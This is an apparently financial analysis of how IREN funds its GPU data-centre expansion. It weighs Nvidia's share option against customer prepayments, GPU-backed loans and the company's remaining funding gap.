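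1. On 19 May an IREN subsidiary agreed to buy the systems from Dell, and the parent company guaranteed payment unconditionally.
2. Dell ships the systems in batches, and IREN must pay for each batch within 30 days of shipment.
3. IREN installs and tests the GPUs at Childress. It aims to commission them in early 2027.
4. If these GPUs count towards vesting, Nvidia gains the right to buy about 1.2 million shares for roughly $87 million, a little over 5% of the Dell bill.
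5. Nvidia can then wait until 2031, and has a financial reason to pay only if the shares are above $70.

This wait is one of the shorter ones because the Childress halls already exist. Roberts said that for a new site, spending on items such as steel and transformers starts a couple of years before commissioning. IREN took about 14 months to go from groundworks to a working GPU cluster at the first Microsoft hall, which it considers fast.

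The exercise money would probably come too late even to repay the debt on the GPUs that unlock it. IREN's loan for the Mackenzie site falls due two and a half years after IREN draws the money, according to 金融界's *Blue Owl(OWL.US)联手PIMCO，为IREN(IREN.US)量身定制24亿美元GPU融资* (2026). IREN would have to repay anything it drew in late 2026 by mid-2029, almost two years before the option expires.

The other timing problem is that Nvidia is least likely to pay when IREN most needs cash, as the autumn showed. Roberts described the capital markets as open and supportive on the May call, but by the November call he was describing a severe dislocation. IREN's shares closed at $18.03 that day, and about $6 billion of the remaining $15 billion of capex had no funding.

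Exercising the whole option would have raised $2.1 billion, a third of the $6 billion gap, but Nvidia had no reason to pay $70 for shares trading at $18. Even a higher share price would not have helped much, because IREN had probably deployed only enough GPUs for Nvidia to buy $151 million of shares, or 2.5% of the gap. To raise the $6 billion by selling shares at early December's price, IREN would have to issue about 414 million, nearly doubling its share count.

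Construction delays affect IREN's cash more than the vested part of the option does. Finishing the 2026 programme should raise annualised revenue from $1 billion to more than $4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). Each month of delay therefore postpones about $250 million of revenue, though customers have paid for some of it in advance.

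### What pays for the construction instead

IREN raised about $19 billion in the 12 months to August, according to Lewis. Nearly $16 billion came from customer prepayments, GPU financing and convertible notes. About $3 billion came from selling shares, which is more than Nvidia would pay to exercise the whole option.

GPU financing is borrowing secured by the processors and the customer contracts they serve. Microsoft agreed to prepay 20% of its contract's value, about $1.9 billion, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The prepayment and the $3.6 billion loan at about 6% together cover almost all of the GPU cost.

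IREN has borrowed another $2.8 billion to buy GPUs for customers with weaker credit. This includes the $2.4 billion for Mackenzie at 9%, which covers 90% of the GPU cost. A group led by the asset manager Blue Owl, including funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO, provided the $2.4 billion, half as a term loan and half as notes.

Customers have been paying a growing share of the cost of the GPUs upfront. IREN reported in August that recent prepayments covered 45 to 55% of that cost, and in November that they covered about 90% on newly signed business. Ehsan (2026), in *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips*, attributes the 90% figure to "a customer", so it may not yet be typical.

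Applied to a GPU that costs $70,000, these terms give:

| Source | Money per GPU | When IREN gets it | What IREN gives in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's option | $3,500 | After deployment, if Nvidia exercises | 50 shares |
| Prepayment, August terms | $31,500–38,500 | Before service begins | Computing time |
| Prepayment, best November terms | $63,000 | Before service begins | Computing time |
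| Mackenzie debt | $63,000 | As IREN buys the equipment | Repayment after two and a half years, with 9% interest |

Interest on the Mackenzie debt comes to $5,670 per GPU in the first year. Nvidia's $3,500 would pay about seven months of it.

#### How little equity IREN says it needs

Roberts argued in August that prepayments and debt together leave little for shareholders to fund. Suppose a GPU and its share of the building cost $105,000. If IREN borrows $63,000 and the customer prepays $35,000, half the cost of the GPU, that leaves $7,000 for shareholders to fund. The $3,500 from Nvidia's option would cover half of that, but only about 3% of the total cost.

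But IREN still has to earn the money to repay the debt. It estimates that recent three-year contracts pay back the cost of the GPUs in about two years, after direct costs. At that rate, three years of payments would bring in about $105,000 per GPU. IREN would have received $35,000 of this in advance and spent it on construction, leaving about $70,000 to collect. It would owe $63,000 plus interest, due before the contract ended.

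On these figures, almost all of the contract's cash is already committed, so IREN's profit depends on what it can earn from the GPUs after the contract ends. IREN recently signed new multi-year contracts for its older H100 GPUs at twice their previous price, which is a good sign. Longer contracts would also leave it more room for profit.

IREN would never have to repay money from Nvidia, so a dollar of it would be worth more to IREN than a dollar of extra debt, provided the money came while IREN was still building.

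#### How IREN plans to fill the $6 billion gap

In November IREN had about $9 billion in cash and undrawn commitments toward the remaining $15 billion of capex. In August it had reported $14 billion of cash and committed funding. The drop matches the $5 billion it spent in the September quarter.

For the rest, management listed possible sources worth $12 billion to $15 billion, excluding convertible notes and share sales. IREN would borrow against data centres and GPUs it has not yet pledged to lenders, and against its contract income. If the estimate holds, these sources would provide at least twice the amount needed to fill the gap.

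Raising $12 billion to $15 billion may be optimistic. IREN expects to own $10 billion of unpledged data centres by June 2027, plus $6 billion of unpledged GPUs, so it would have to borrow 75 to 94% of the value of these $16 billion of assets. Lenders have already advanced 90% on GPUs at Mackenzie, but IREN had not announced a loan against its data centres by the November call. About $4 billion of those data centres did not exist yet, so IREN has to pay for them before it can offer them as finished security.

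Management did not appear to be relying on Nvidia's option. Lewis's August plan listed cash, $8 billion of further GPU financing and prepayments, data-centre loans, operating cash flow and "corporate sources". Neither he nor Roberts mentioned the option on the August call, even when analysts asked how IREN would pay for the programme.

### Management's reply and Nvidia's other support

In May, an analyst from the investment bank Needham asked how IREN would finance 5 gigawatts. According to the transcript filed by IREN, Roberts replied that the company did not need all the capital on the first day. He said construction would take years, funding would be "progressive over time", and revenue from finished sites would help pay for later ones.

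This is a fair objection to comparing IREN's present cash with the cost of all 5 gigawatts, which would be about $135 billion at the Microsoft halls' density and $105,000 per GPU. No company of IREN's size could raise that much at once. But spreading the cost over time does not increase Nvidia's contribution, and IREN would have to build more than half of the 5 gigawatts after the option had fully vested.

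In November, IREN still had to raise $6 billion, and the "other support mechanisms" that Roberts had mentioned in May could have helped. No loan, guarantee or direct share purchase from Nvidia appears in the August transcript or in 金融界's account of the November call. The discussions may be continuing, but they don't seem to have produced any financing specific to IREN.

In August, Lewis pointed to Nvidia's financing plan with six financial firms. The plan could make borrowing easier for IREN, but also for its competitors. IREN is also using Nvidia software called Max-LPS, which manages the power that GPUs draw so that a site can run more of them on the same grid connection. The software does not supply cash, but it could save IREN some construction because more GPUs would share each building. It would also help the option vest sooner.

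### Whether the link with Nvidia made borrowing cheaper

The Microsoft financing is poor evidence of any effect. On the day IREN announced the option, it already expected prepayments and GPU financing to cover about 95% of the Microsoft GPU cost, and in August the figure was 96%. The average interest rate of about 3% that Roberts gave in May is not evidence of a special discount either, because he appears to have counted the prepayments as interest-free money. With $3.6 billion at 6% and $1.9 billion at 0%, the average is nearly 4%.

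The Mackenzie debt came after the option, but IREN has no similar loan from before May to compare it with. Kurt Tenenbaum, a managing director at Blue Owl, described the Mackenzie deal as a combination of GPU equipment finance and direct lending to IREN, which suggests that the lenders considered IREN's own strength, possibly including Nvidia's backing, as well as the equipment.

Rates were also falling for other borrowers. Lewis told analysts that private lenders had earned returns in the mid-teens when GPU financing began, while deals backed by investment-grade customers now cost around 6%. A cheaper loan for IREN could therefore reflect a more mature market rather than Nvidia's involvement.

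The cloud contract is more likely than the option to lower IREN's borrowing costs. Nvidia accounts for $3.4 billion, or 17%, of IREN's $20.3 billion of contracted future revenue, and IREN counts it among its investment-grade customers. If lenders financed 90% of the $1.6 billion Dell purchase at 6% instead of 9%, IREN would save about $43 million in interest in the first year.

IREN has not yet shown that it can get such a rate. It was already arranging GPU financing for the Dell systems in May, but in November it still listed a loan backed by the Nvidia contract among its next priorities. The planned loan will also rely on a contract with an unnamed AI laboratory, so its rate will reflect more than lenders' view of Nvidia's promise to pay.
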